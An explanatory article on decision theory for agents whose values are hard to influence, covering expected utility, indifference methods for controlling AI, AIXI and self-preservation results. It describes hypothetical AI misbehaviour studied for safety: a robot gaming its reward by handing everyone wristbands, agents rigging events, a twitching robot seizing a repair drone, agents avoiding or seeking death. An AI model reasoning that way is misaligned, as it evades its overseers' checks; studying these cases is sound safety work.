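# Agents with hard-to-influence values: whether they would do nothing, and how acting for unlikely worlds can do harm in others

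## What does it mean for an agent's values to be hard to influence?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between acts based on what it believes and what it cares about, such as a person, a charity or a computer program. An agent's values are hard to influence when it can do little or nothing to affect the things it cares about. A historian who wants only that the Library of Alexandria had never burned can do nothing about it, and a voter who cares only about who wins a national election can do very little. It is not obvious how such an agent would behave, and working it out takes a few tools from the theory of choice under uncertainty.

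### Expected utility

A *possible world* is one complete way things might be, and the agent gives each possible world some probability. The agent's *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To find the *expected utility* of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of the act's outcome in each world by that world's probability, then adds up the results. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, or any of the top acts if several tie.

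The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The example groups all the worlds in which it rains into one state and all the worlds in which it doesn't into another, which is harmless in this case.

| Possible world | Probability | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
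| It rains | 0.6 | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 0 (wet) | +5 |
| It does not rain | 0.4 | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 10 (dry, free) | −5 |
| Expected utility | | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The walker should take the umbrella. The last column gives the same answer more quickly, because the walker needs only the differences between two acts, a and b, to compare them.

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ p(w) × [U(a, w) − U(b, w)]

The sum is over all possible worlds w, where p(w) is the probability of w and U(a, w) is the utility of doing a in w. For the umbrella, the sum is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1.

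Now suppose the walker also thinks there is a 50% chance that a flood has closed the path, so that there will be no walk and the umbrella will make no difference. The probabilities of a wet walk and a dry walk fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the sum becomes 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The possible flood halves the umbrella's advantage but cannot reverse it. How much the walker would enjoy a day at home doesn't matter, because that utility is the same with or without the umbrella. In general, a world where two acts yield the same utility does not affect which of them is better.

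*Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this step with a bet on a fair coin. Correctly calling heads wins $10,000 and correctly calling tails wins $100, but there is a 3% chance that the host has left and the game is off. The player should call heads, because they would prefer heads if they knew the game was on and would not care if they knew it was off, and their call does not affect whether the host has left.

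Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, states this step as a principle: if two acts lead to the same outcome whenever some condition fails, and the agent's choice has no effect on whether the condition holds, the agent may compare the acts on the supposition that it holds. He then proves, under mild assumptions, that any theory obeying the principle must give advice that shifts as the agent changes its mind about what it will do. Orthodox causal decision theory keeps the principle, but some philosophers find such shifting advice unacceptable and would rather give the principle up.

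The formula also assumes, as causal decision theorists do, that p(w) stays the same whichever act the agent chooses. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each world *given* the act, so for them an act can be attractive because it is evidence of something good that it does not cause. The rest of the discussion uses the causal version unless otherwise noted.

### Influence

The *influence* an agent has in a possible world is the gap in utility between the best and the worst act open to it there:

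influence(w) = max U(a, w) − min U(a, w), taken over all available acts a

The walker's influence is 5 in the rain, 5 in the dry and 0 if the path is closed. An *unaffectable world* is one where every available act yields the same utility, as when the path is closed. A *high-influence world* is one where the choice changes utility a great deal. The utilities of two acts in a world differ by at most the agent's influence there, so each world can change the difference in their expected utilities by at most its probability times that influence. A very improbable world can therefore matter as much as a probable one if the agent's influence in it is large enough.

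Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, use almost the same measure under the name "state importance". Both *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) define it as the value of the best action in a situation minus the value of the worst. The later paper credits the measure to Amir and Amir (2018) and mentions an alternative, the value of the best action minus the average value. If one of a hundred available buttons causes a catastrophe, the gap between best and worst is huge, but the gap between best and average is modest. In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* found that the important positions were those right beside the food, where a player hardly needs guidance. A large gap means that the choice matters a lot,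 though it may be easy to make.

Nor is a high-influence world a good one to be in. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine a man called Jon who can join the rescue after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, his help saves six more people and fourteen still die. If it is mild, his help saves two more and one still dies. Jon's influence, counted in lives, is three times as large in the severe case, and a benevolent Jon would hope for the mild one. (Jon should help either way.)

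Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change how expected utility theory ranks an agent's options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But multiplying does change the agent's influence, by the same factor in every world. So an agent whose influence is a millionth of a unit in every world may make exactly the same choices as one whose influence is one unit in every world. Calling an agent's influence small is therefore meaningful only in comparison with its influence in another world or with how much luck changes.

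### Small influence, rare influence and none

An average utilitarian, who values a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, has very little influence if the population is enormous. In *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ individuals have zero welfare whatever the agent does, and that the agent must choose which of two far smaller populations to add. If one has ten more units of total welfare than the other, choosing it raises the average by about 10⁻⁹⁹. The average utilitarian should still pick the population with the greater total, because even a tiny difference in the average ranks the options. If the agent's influence is about equally tiny in every world, multiplying all the utilities by 10¹⁰⁰ turns the case into an ordinary choice.

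A single voter, by contrast, leaves the winner unchanged in nearly every possible world but decides the election in a few. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates that the average chance of casting the decisive vote in the 2008 American presidential election was 1 in 60 million, and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, in a single-level election that is not a foregone conclusion, this chance cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters. The proof assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. A vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger electorate, but if the benefit of electing the better candidate grows with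 the number of citizens, the chance multiplied by the benefit need not shrink as the country grows.

Small and rare influence can also combine. Suppose an average utilitarian gives a tiny probability to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only being with any welfare. In that world her own welfare is the average, so one extra unit for her raises it by one. In a world of ten billion people, a million units given to others raise the average by only 0.0001. She should therefore prefer one unit for herself to a million for others once her probability for solipsism passes roughly 1 in 10,000, and a larger population would lower that threshold. Tarsney argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that such considerations can overwhelm everything else in an average utilitarian's decisions. He leaves open whether the right response is to reject the view of value, change the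 decision theory or accept egoism.

The historian who cares only about the Library of Alexandria has no influence in any world, provided she is certain that nobody can affect the past. The utility of each world depends on what happened to the library and never on her act, so every term in the difference formula is zero and all her acts tie. She is *indifferent*, so she may do anything, including nothing. But if she gives any probability to a physics in which someone could still save the library, she has influence in at least one possible world and is in the same position as the voter. On evidential decision theory, she might have a preference even without such a world, if one of her acts would be a sign that the library had survived.

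Having values that are hard to influence is different from already knowing how things turned out. Gallow describes a time traveller who sets out to save the library, even though he knows from the history books that it burns. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and the traveller does not know which. Whichever general has the orders, stopping him would prevent the fire. The traveller therefore has great influence in both possible worlds, although he can be sure that he will stop the wrong man.

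### Two other meanings of the phrase

People also call an agent's values hard to influence when they mean that its goals resist change. A dictator's desire for a palace may be unshakeable, but he can satisfy it by building one. The historian might lose interest in the library after one good conversation, but until then she could still do nothing for it. Resistance to change raises its own problems. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent learning new values already has some, and that these can affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process.

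The other meaning is more technical. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study programs that must find out what they should value while already acting on their best guess. The thing such a program learns is a *reward function*, which scores complete histories of actions and observations much as a utility function scores outcomes. The authors call the learning process *uninfluenceable* when facts about the environment settle which reward function is right and the agent can only discover those facts. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a history h must come from the agent's beliefs about which world it is in:

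P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10, while medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. If it knows only that the parents agree, either parent's answer reveals a fact that the child did not influence, and the process is uninfluenceable. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Asking one parent rather than the other then doesn't make "banker" more likely, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides its career.

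An instruction to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago is also uninfluenceable. If the instruction is instead to maximise whatever reward will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can influence it by writing the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues fix this by having the agent maximise the reward that *would* have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery gives it no information about what would have been in the envelope otherwise.

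The agent cannot change which reward function is right, but it can change how much reward it earns, so it is not in the historian's position. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid in which the agent can walk to some money, to a stethoscope or to either parent, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. If "doctor" is the right answer, going straight to the stethoscope earns 0.9 and going straight to the money earns −0.1. If the parents agree and both answers are equally likely, the best plan is to ask the father, who stands nearer, and act on his reply. This earns 5.2 on average, compared with 4.9 for going straight to the money. The agent therefore has plenty of influence over its reward, and a reason to learn which answer is right. Much human feedback lacks this simple structure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), for example, models people whose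 preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI system does.

### From acts to policies

"Ask the father, then go where he says" is a *policy*, a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe. An agent can choose each act as it comes, or it can choose a complete policy in advance and follow it. The distinction matters because the same observation can occur in many possible worlds. An agent that cannot tell two worlds apart must behave the same way in both (or randomise in the same way), even if it chose that behaviour for the sake of only one of them.

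Two questions remain about an agent that assigns nearly all its probability to worlds where it has little or no influence. Would it do nothing, or act for the sake of the unlikely worlds where its choice matters? If it acts, what would the same behaviour do in the other worlds, where the agent may have nothing to lose but other people might?

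## Would such an agent do nothing?

It is natural to expect that an agent with no way to affect what it cares about would do nothing. People act for reasons, and such an agent seems to have none. Armstrong makes a similar point about an agent with no values at all, which would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn. (He credits the point to the psychologist Steven Pinker.)

The claim that such an agent would do nothing comes up on AI forums in discussions of *ontological crises*, in which an agent discovers that the world is not made of the things its values refer to. For example, an AI that maximises pleasure over time might learn from relativity that there is no single universal time, and would then have to decide what its goal means. If its revised values turn out to be ones it cannot influence, some writers expect it to become "catatonic" and stop acting. According to a wiki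 entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI that lost all ability to comprehend the world would pose no threat at all, but one that re-evaluated its preferences after a crisis could become very unfriendly.

Suppose the crisis leaves the AI caring about the exact position of every molecule in the atmosphere, with utilities assigned at random to arrangements that look identical to us. The AI can open a window or light a furnace, but either act could lead to a vast range of arrangements, with good and bad ones mixed in the same proportions. The AI still has influence, because opening the window changes where the molecules end up, and in any given possible world that makes things better or worse. But it cannot tell which, and the possible gains and losses cancel, so all its acts have the same expected utility. It is as indifferent as the historian who cares only about the Library of Alexandria, though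 for a different reason. An AI that could place each molecule individually would not be indifferent.

The argument for inactivity is more convincing if the agent dislikes effort. It will then prefer resting to any act whose expected benefit is smaller than the effort involved. If the agent has very little influence, this might rule out everything it could do, even though its influence is not exactly zero.

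### Small stakes

Expected utility theory has no threshold below which a gain stops counting. To see why rescaling leaves an agent's choices unchanged, replace its utility function U with V = c × U + d, where c is any positive number and d is any number. The probabilities of the possible worlds add up to 1, so the expected value of V for each act is c times the expected value of U, plus d. When the agent compares two acts, a and b, the d cancels:

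EV(a) − EV(b) = c × [EU(a) − EU(b)]

Since c is positive, the difference keeps its sign. If small stakes made an agent inactive, someone could make it active again just by changing the units of its utilities.

An act that has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of producing one unit of utility, and otherwise changes nothing, has an expected benefit of 10⁻¹⁵ units, so the agent should take it rather than do nothing. If the effort of acting lowers utility by 10⁻¹² units, the act is worse than doing nothing by 9.99 × 10⁻¹³ units, and the agent should do nothing. Multiplying all the utilities by 10¹⁵ turns the expected benefit into 1 and the loss into 1,000, which leaves the choice the same. The agent would act if the chance of success rose above 10⁻¹², or if the possible gain grew to more than 1,000 of the original units.

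Acting has a downside for an agent only if the agent loses something it cares about. People dislike being tired, and they have other uses for their time and money. A program that cares only about saving the library has no such concerns unless its designers add them. It might still care about electricity, but only because using power now could lower its already tiny chance of succeeding later. Suppose it has enough power for one attempt, which has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success today or a 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance next year. The program should wait until next year and then act, since it has no chance of success if it never uses the power.

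A real computer might miss such small differences because it rounds numbers. The usual format for decimal numbers keeps about 16 significant digits. It can store 10⁻¹⁵ by itself, but if the computer adds 10⁻¹⁵ to 1,000, rounding erases the addition. Adding a constant to every utility therefore changes no preferences in theory, but in practice it can erase one if the program calculates each act's total utility before comparing them. The program would then treat the acts as tied, which gives it no reason to prefer doing nothing.

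### Ties

An indifferent agent can do anything without making a mistake by its own standards, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. A program might go through its options in order and keep the first one with the highest score. It would do nothing if "do nothing" came first on the list, but it would open the valve if "open the valve" came first. A program that breaks ties at random would behave erratically.

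People who feel that nothing matters are not really indifferent, so they don't show that indifference leads to inactivity. Someone in that state still gets dressed and speaks in sentences, and doesn't send random signals to their muscles. If they say they stay in bed because it is easiest, they still care about ease. More accurately, the things they used to value most now matter much less to them, so small efforts weigh more heavily in their decisions.

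Suppose a random number generator controls a robot's motors, so that the robot twitches for as long as it works. The robot doesn't calculate utilities, but an observer can always find a utility function that its behaviour maximises. One such function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of movements the robot makes and 0 to every other sequence. A function that assigns 0 to everything fits just as well, so constant movement is compatible with caring about nothing.

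A robot that *valued* twitching might behave quite differently. It might look for spare parts and a reliable power supply so that it could go on twitching. Whether it would do so depends on how much it values later twitches compared with the present one. One utility function proposed for the robot gives a twitch at step t a value of 1/3ᵗ:

U = Σ (1/3ᵗ) × (1 if the robot twitches at step t, and 0 if it does not), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

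The first twitch is worth 1, while all the later ones together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. The same ratio holds at every step, so the robot would never give up a twitch to protect later ones. If each twitch were instead worth 0.9 times the one before, the later twitches could be worth 9 in total. The robot would then have good reason to pause its twitching to secure its power supply, if it could not do both at once.

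Some forum writers object that even the robot with the first utility function could become dangerous if its motor failed. It would do whatever let it twitch again soonest, which might include taking control of a repair drone. Others reply that in the standard mathematical model of an agent, every action is always available. "Twitch" means sending a signal to the motor, which the robot can do even if the motor is broken. The critics answer that people can interfere with real machines in ways the model leaves out. Much of this disagreement is about what the utility function counts. If the robot values the movement, it has a reason to get a broken motor repaired, but it has no such reason if it values sending the signal.

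The robot with the random number generator has no reason to do either, because it doesn't plan. Similarly, an indifferent agent that twitches or rests because of its tie-breaking rule won't do anything to make sure it can keep doing so. If someone switched the rule, it wouldn't object.

A complicated system might not behave as a single agent once its overall values stopped favouring any option. Suppose an AI contains a component that manages its memory, which originally served the AI's main goal. If that goal no longer gives any direction, the memory manager might keep running and end up determining most of what the system does. This could be harmful even though the AI as a whole had no preference between its options. The AI would also have no reason to shut itself down safely, since it would no longer prefer a safe shutdown to anything else. Designers who want it to shut down in these circumstances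 have to arrange that in advance.

### Defaults and cut-offs

The simplest arrangement is a rule to do nothing whenever the best options tie. The rule makes the historian inactive, at least if she is certain that nobody can affect the past. But it has no effect on an agent that can act at no loss for a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of one unit, because its options don't tie. To keep this agent inactive, the designers could give inactivity a bonus of 10⁻¹² units, which has the same effect as subtracting 10⁻¹² units for every act. Penalties on an agent's side effects can work in much the same way.

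*Anti-Pascaline agent*, an essay on AI control, describes another approach, in which the agent ignores small chances altogether. The name refers to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The agent has a *precision* ε, a small number such as 0.001, and chooses a complete policy at the start. For each policy, it finds a ceiling, the lowest utility that it has at most an ε chance of exceeding. It also finds a floor, the highest utility that it has at most an ε chance of falling below. It then calculates the policy's expected utility, counting any utility above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling and any utility below the floor as equal to the floor. It picks the policy with the highest result.

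The essay illustrates the rule with coupons that cost ε² each and may pay out one unit of utility. If ε is 0.001, each coupon costs 0.000001. If a coupon has a 0.00075 chance of paying out, the agent ignores the prize because the chance is less than ε, and so refuses the coupon even though its expected value is 750 times its price. If the chance is 0.0015, the agent counts the prize in full and buys. The price breaks ties, since the agent would be indifferent to the 0.00075 coupon if it were free. The cut-off has the same effect as removing the agent's influence. Both leave the agent indifferent, and it becomes inactive only if acting slightly reduces its utility or inaction is its default.

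Because the agent evaluates whole policies, small chances can add up. If it expects to be able to buy two of the 0.00075 coupons, it buys both, since together they give it an almost 0.0015 chance of winning something. Similarly, an agent with a precision of 10⁻⁹ would ignore a thousand opportunities to act that each had a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success. But if it expected ten million independent ones, it would act on them, because the chance of at least one success would be about 10⁻⁸. So whether the agent takes the first opportunity can depend on how many more it expects.

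Things become more complicated if the agent has to delegate its decisions to a subagent. In the essay's examples, the subagent considers each offer separately when it arrives, and the original agent, whose own ε is 0.001, can choose only the subagent's precision, ε. A lower ε makes the subagent ignore fewer chances. *Anti-Pascaline agent* shows that the best ε for the subagent can be lower than the original agent's, higher or the same, depending on what the subagent will be offered.

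| Offers the subagent will receive | Chance of a prize if it buys everything, as judged beforehand | What the original agent wants | Subagent's ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coupon with a 0.00075 chance | 0.00075 | Refuse | Can stay at 0.001 |
| Two coupons, each with a 0.00075 chance | About 0.0015 | Buy both | Below 0.00075 |
| A 50% chance of being offered a coupon with a 0.0015 chance | 0.00075 | Refuse | Above 0.0015 |
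| Either a coupon with a 0.00075 chance or a double-prize coupon with a 0.00105 chance, equally likely | 0.0009 | Refuse either | Above 0.00105 |

In the third case, the original agent accounts for the possibility of no offer. The subagent acts only after an offer arrives, when the chance of winning has already risen to 0.0015. With an ε of 0.001, it would therefore buy a coupon that the original agent wants it to refuse. Learning something irrelevant does not create this conflict if the successors also choose complete policies. The essay proves, under some mild assumptions, that if an agent's successors will first learn a fact with no bearing on utility, the agent will design them as copies of itself, except perhaps in how they break ties.

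A cut-off can also make an agent reckless, because the agent then ignores unlikely losses as well as unlikely gains. One commenter on the essay imagines a self-driving car that ignores risks below 1 in 10,000. It might overtake into oncoming traffic whenever the chance of a crash was just below that. After 10,000 such manoeuvres, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%. An agent that chose a complete policy would take this accumulated risk into account, but one that applied the cut-off to each manoeuvre would not. Another commenter suggests that the agent could get around its own cut-off by setting up a kind of insurance company. The company would buy rewards that individual subagents would ignore as too unlikely, paying roughly their expected value, which would give the subagents a reason to pursue them.

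A more basic objection is that the cut-off misrepresents what the agent values. With ε at 0.001, the agent would refuse to give up 1 unit for a 0.0005 chance of 4,000 units, which is worth 2 units in expectation. According to the objector, anyone who approves of this refusal either doesn't trust the probability or doesn't really value the prize at 4,000, and should correct whichever number is wrong. The reply in the discussion is that people's values are firm in everyday cases but much more tentative when the stakes are extreme, so a rule that limits the damage may be useful. Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever reasonable to ignore small probabilities. Either way, the cut-off causes the anti-Pascaline agent's inaction, since an ordinary maximiser with the same utility function would have bought the coupon.

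### An exception to rescaling

Adding a constant to an agent's utilities leaves its choices unchanged only if the constant applies to every outcome. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case where it doesn't. They study AIXI and some closely related agents. AIXI is an idealised agent that no real computer could run, but it can learn to predict any environment a computer program could simulate. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it observes nothing more and takes no further actions. They prove the agent then behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

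Suppose an agent that knows its environment can earn 0.6 at every step for as long as it lives. Death gives it 0 from then on, so it avoids death. Now subtract 1 from all the rewards it can receive while alive, so that they range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Staying alive gives it −0.4 per step, death still gives it 0, and the agent seeks death. If the designers had listed death as an explicit outcome and subtracted 1 from its reward too, death would have given −1 per step and the agent would have gone on avoiding it. (Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't cause the problem, because zero stays at zero.)

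Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, while an agent with only negative rewards takes such an action if it can. Their proofs exclude cases where every available action has a value of exactly 0, because the agent then has no interesting decision to make.

Suppose an agent seems to have no influence over its rewards because it receives 0.5 at every step whatever it does. If none of its acts affects how long it lives, they are all equally good. But if some acts put its life at risk, it has a reason to avoid them, because death would reduce its reward to 0. If it received −0.5 at every step, it would have a reason to choose the risky acts. In this model, only an agent whose reward is always exactly 0 is indifferent to its own survival.

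AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends towards zero, even if the true chance does not. But it may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An AIXI with a fixed positive reward could therefore avoid the cliff while giving less and less weight to the dangers it had already survived.

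Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could make itself far more intelligent than people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that it would be difficult to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. Such an agent would have good reason to keep acting until it found a way to die.

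## What does an agent do if it believes its acts usually change nothing?

When an agent compares its options, it can ignore the worlds where its acts change nothing, as the walker with the umbrella could ignore the flood. It therefore chooses as if those worlds did not exist, even if it is probably in one of them.

### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this *effective disbelief* and propose using it to control AI systems. For example, a designer might want a machine to act as if nobody would ever switch it off, without giving it false beliefs about the off switch.

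Let Z be the event that the machine should disregard. Z must be *unriggable*, which means that the agent's policy never affects the probability of Z, whatever has happened so far. The designer replaces the original reward function R with

R′ = I × c + (1 − I) × R

where I is 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't, and c is any constant. The theorem is that an agent maximising R′ behaves in the same way as an agent that maximises R and acts as if Z were impossible.

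The proof is short. After a history h, the expected value of R′ under a policy π is

P(Z | h) × c + P(not Z | h) × E(R | not Z, h, π)

Because Z is unriggable, the two probabilities are the same for every policy. The first term is therefore a constant, and the second is the expected reward of an agent that has ruled out Z, multiplied by a fixed positive number. Both agents rank the policies identically. (If the agent already knows that Z has happened, the multiplier is zero and all its policies tie.)

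Suppose a radio operator cares only about how many sailors on a lost ship survive, and believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his transmitter works. If it is broken, 5 sailors will survive whatever he does. If it works, 10 will survive if he sends the ship north, 4 if he sends it south, and 5 if he stays silent.

| Option | Transmitter broken (0.999) | Transmitter works (0.001) | Expected survivors |
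|---|---|---|---|
| Send the ship north | 5 | 10 | 5.005 |
| Stay silent | 5 | 5 | 5.000 |
| Send the ship south | 5 | 4 | 4.999 |

An operator who was certain that the transmitter worked would rank the options in the same order.

The result depends on both of the theorem's conditions. If sending a message used battery power worth 0.01 survivors in every world, silence would be better than sending when the transmitter was broken. The operator would stay silent, even though he would still send the ship north if he were sure the transmitter worked.

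Leaving the battery aside, suppose that if the transmitter failed, another station would take over and save 20 sailors. Sending the ship north would then be worth 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 10 = 19.99. But if the operator could break the transmitter himself, he would, because that would guarantee that 20 sailors are saved. The failure would then no longer be unriggable, and the fixed reward after a failure would give him a reason to cause one.

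Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and the robot guesses correctly from their appearance two-thirds of the time. It gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for each drink it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 point if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the people afterwards and corrects any mistakes, and the robot loses 1 point for each.

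The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns 0.99 per person on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. To prevent this, the designers can set the reward to zero whenever no human check takes place. The robot's reward then depends on only one person in a hundred, but it cannot tell in advance whom the human will check, so it acts as if everyone will be checked. Giving a wristband to a teenager no longer leads to a sale, because the human would take it away, so the robot only tries to avoid fines. With people who look old enough, giving a wristband is a mistake a third of the time and refusing is a mistake two-thirds of the time, so the robot gives them wristbands and refuses everyone else.

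### AIXI

The same reasoning has a stranger consequence for AIXI, the idealised agent that Martin and colleagues used to study death. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a theoretical standard for intelligent behaviour. At each step it chooses an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that takes its actions as input and produces percepts as output. It discards the programs that disagree with what it has seen and gives the remaining ones more weight the shorter they are, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. It then works out

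value of a policy = Σ 2^(−length of p) × (total reward the policy earns if p is the environment)

where the sum is over all programs p that fit its history, and follows the policy with the highest value.

The learning part of this procedure is called Solomonoff induction. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), it learns extremely fast. If the true process is computable and someone who already knew it would make E errors in predicting it, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus an amount that grows no faster than the square root of E. Any real machine could only approximate this procedure. A program's length depends on the programming language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly.

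### "AIXI and Existential Despair"

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks what an approximate AIXI would come to believe if it ran on a physical computer. The computer sits in an indestructible box, where one wire carries percepts in and another carries actions out. The universe outside follows simple laws that the agent can discover. Christiano first pretends that the agent learns as well as perfect Solomonoff induction would, and compares two programs it might arrive at.

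In Model 1, the universe follows the laws of physics except at the output wire, where AIXI's choices set the signal directly. In Model 2, the universe follows the laws of physics everywhere, including inside AIXI's computer. The computer's circuits determine the signal on the output wire, and the choices AIXI feeds into the model have no effect.

Both models predict the agent's percepts perfectly, because the circuits produce exactly the signals the agent chooses. The agent can't tell the models apart by doing something unexpected, since the circuits produce the signal for that choice too. The models differ only about what would have happened if the agent had chosen something else. The signal would have been different in Model 1 but not in Model 2.

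Model 2 is shorter because it doesn't need instructions for finding the output wire and overriding the physics there. Christiano supposes these instructions take 10,000 bits, which he considers optimistic. Model 1 therefore has 2^(−10,000) times the weight of Model 2, or about 10^(−3,010). The agent becomes almost certain that its choices have no effect, which is the "despair" of the title.

If these were the only two models, despair would not change the agent's behaviour. Every choice leads to the same reward in Model 2, so the agent would choose as if Model 1 were certain. One commenter on the essay says an agent using Model 2 would "go catatonic" if it relied on causal control, but that would happen only if the agent were certain of Model 2 and broke ties by doing nothing.

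Model 1 is a good guide as long as the computer is safe, because the agent's choices do reach the output wire. But suppose there is no indestructible box and the agent could earn some extra reward by selling its processor for parts. Model 1 implies that the agent would still control the wire without the processor, so selling it seems to have no downside. Model 2 correctly implies that the processor produces the signals, but it also implies that the agent has no control over whether anyone removes the processor. The risk of removal is then the same whatever the agent chooses and doesn't affect its decision, so even an agent that is almost certain its processor produces the signals would sell it.

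### Strange models

Christiano doesn't expect the agent to follow Model 1 for long, if at all, because many other models have far more weight. His example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs a particular 19-bit string. If Model 3 is 100 bits longer than Model 2, its weight is still about 10^2,980 times that of Model 1. So the agent would output the string to see what happened.

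When no reward arrived, it would move on to Model 4, which has a different string. There are 524,288 strings of 19 bits, and many longer strings are also much simpler to describe than the link between the agent and its output wire. Christiano doesn't claim that the agent would go through the strings in order, since other odd models would also affect its choices, but he concludes that its behaviour would almost certainly be arbitrary. The agent still acts for unlikely worlds where its choices matter, but those worlds are nothing like the one its designers had in mind.

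A commenter objects that the strange models should cancel, because for every model in which a string earns a bonus, there is another in which it brings an equal loss, and the two should be equally long. Christiano had already considered this and called it "outlandishly unlikely" that everything would cancel. The pairing would have to be exact. If the program for the loss were one bit longer than the program for the bonus, it would have half the weight, and the half of the bonus that remained would still outweigh Model 1 by a factor of more than 10^2,900. There may also be no equal loss to match the bonus, for instance if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent usually receives 0.1.

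Another commenter asks why Model 2's probability matters at all, since only models that respond to the agent's choices can affect its decisions. This is right about Model 2, and is the same point as Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem. But removing Model 2 still leaves Model 3, so the agent's decisions depend on how the remaining probability is divided between sensible models and silly ones.

### How an approximate version might escape

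A real machine might avoid despair because of its limitations. It is part of the universe, so it can't simulate the whole universe to confirm that Model 2 predicts every signal on the output wire. Model 1 is much easier to check, because the agent can compare each signal with the choice it just made. If the agent treats every unchecked signal as a possible failure of Model 2, Model 2 gradually loses its advantage.

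Suppose the agent thinks Model 2 has a 50% chance of getting each unchecked bit right. The two models would then have equal weight after 10,000 unchecked bits. If the chance were 99.9%, they would reach equal weight after about 6.9 million unchecked bits.

Christiano thinks the escape would probably fail, and that relying on an AI to behave well because it hasn't realised something is fragile. A sensible agent would give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that Model 2 gets *all* the bits right. If that probability were 1%, Model 2 would lose less than 7 bits of its 10,000-bit advantage, however many signals went unchecked.

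The agent might also be able to observe its own hardware. Once it can see a circuit that determines the signal on the output wire, it can predict the signal from physics, and Model 1 loses most of its advantage. Finally, the agent's learning component might save computing time by using the fact that the agent's choices come from an algorithm. It would then assign some probability to the two models being equivalent, and the evidence would eventually shift it towards Model 2.

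### Does AIXI really reason this way?

Cole Wyeth argues in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025) that it doesn't. AIXI's programs receive its actions as a free input, so they don't have to explain where the actions come from. As long as the agent sees its machinery doing what it chose, Wyeth says, its own choice explains the machinery's behavior perfectly, and more simply than any physical account.

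Who is right depends on what the agent already has to describe. In Christiano's example, a short program generates the whole universe, including the agent's computer, so it already gives a physical account of the output wire, and linking the wire to the agent's choices takes extra bits. But an agent that models only its surroundings would need many bits to describe its own computer in enough detail to predict its choices. If using its record of those choices instead saved more than 10,000 bits, Model 1 would be the simpler model.

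Christiano's argument applies mainly to approximations of AIXI, because Model 2 has to include a working copy of the agent. A program can reproduce an approximation's choices, but no program can run AIXI itself.

Wyeth's second reply is that worlds where AIXI's actions don't matter would probably cancel out anyway. Christiano agrees that Model 2 cancels out, so this reply succeeds only if the strange models also cancel out or have less weight than the sensible ones.

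Wyeth is more hopeful about an agent that can notice when someone interferes with its actions. If it sees its machinery fail to do what it should have chosen, it can learn that events in the world affect how reliably the machinery carries out its choices. He thinks a slightly modified AIXI could use this to avoid the *anvil problem*, in which an agent drops an anvil on its own computer because it doesn't know that the computer matters.

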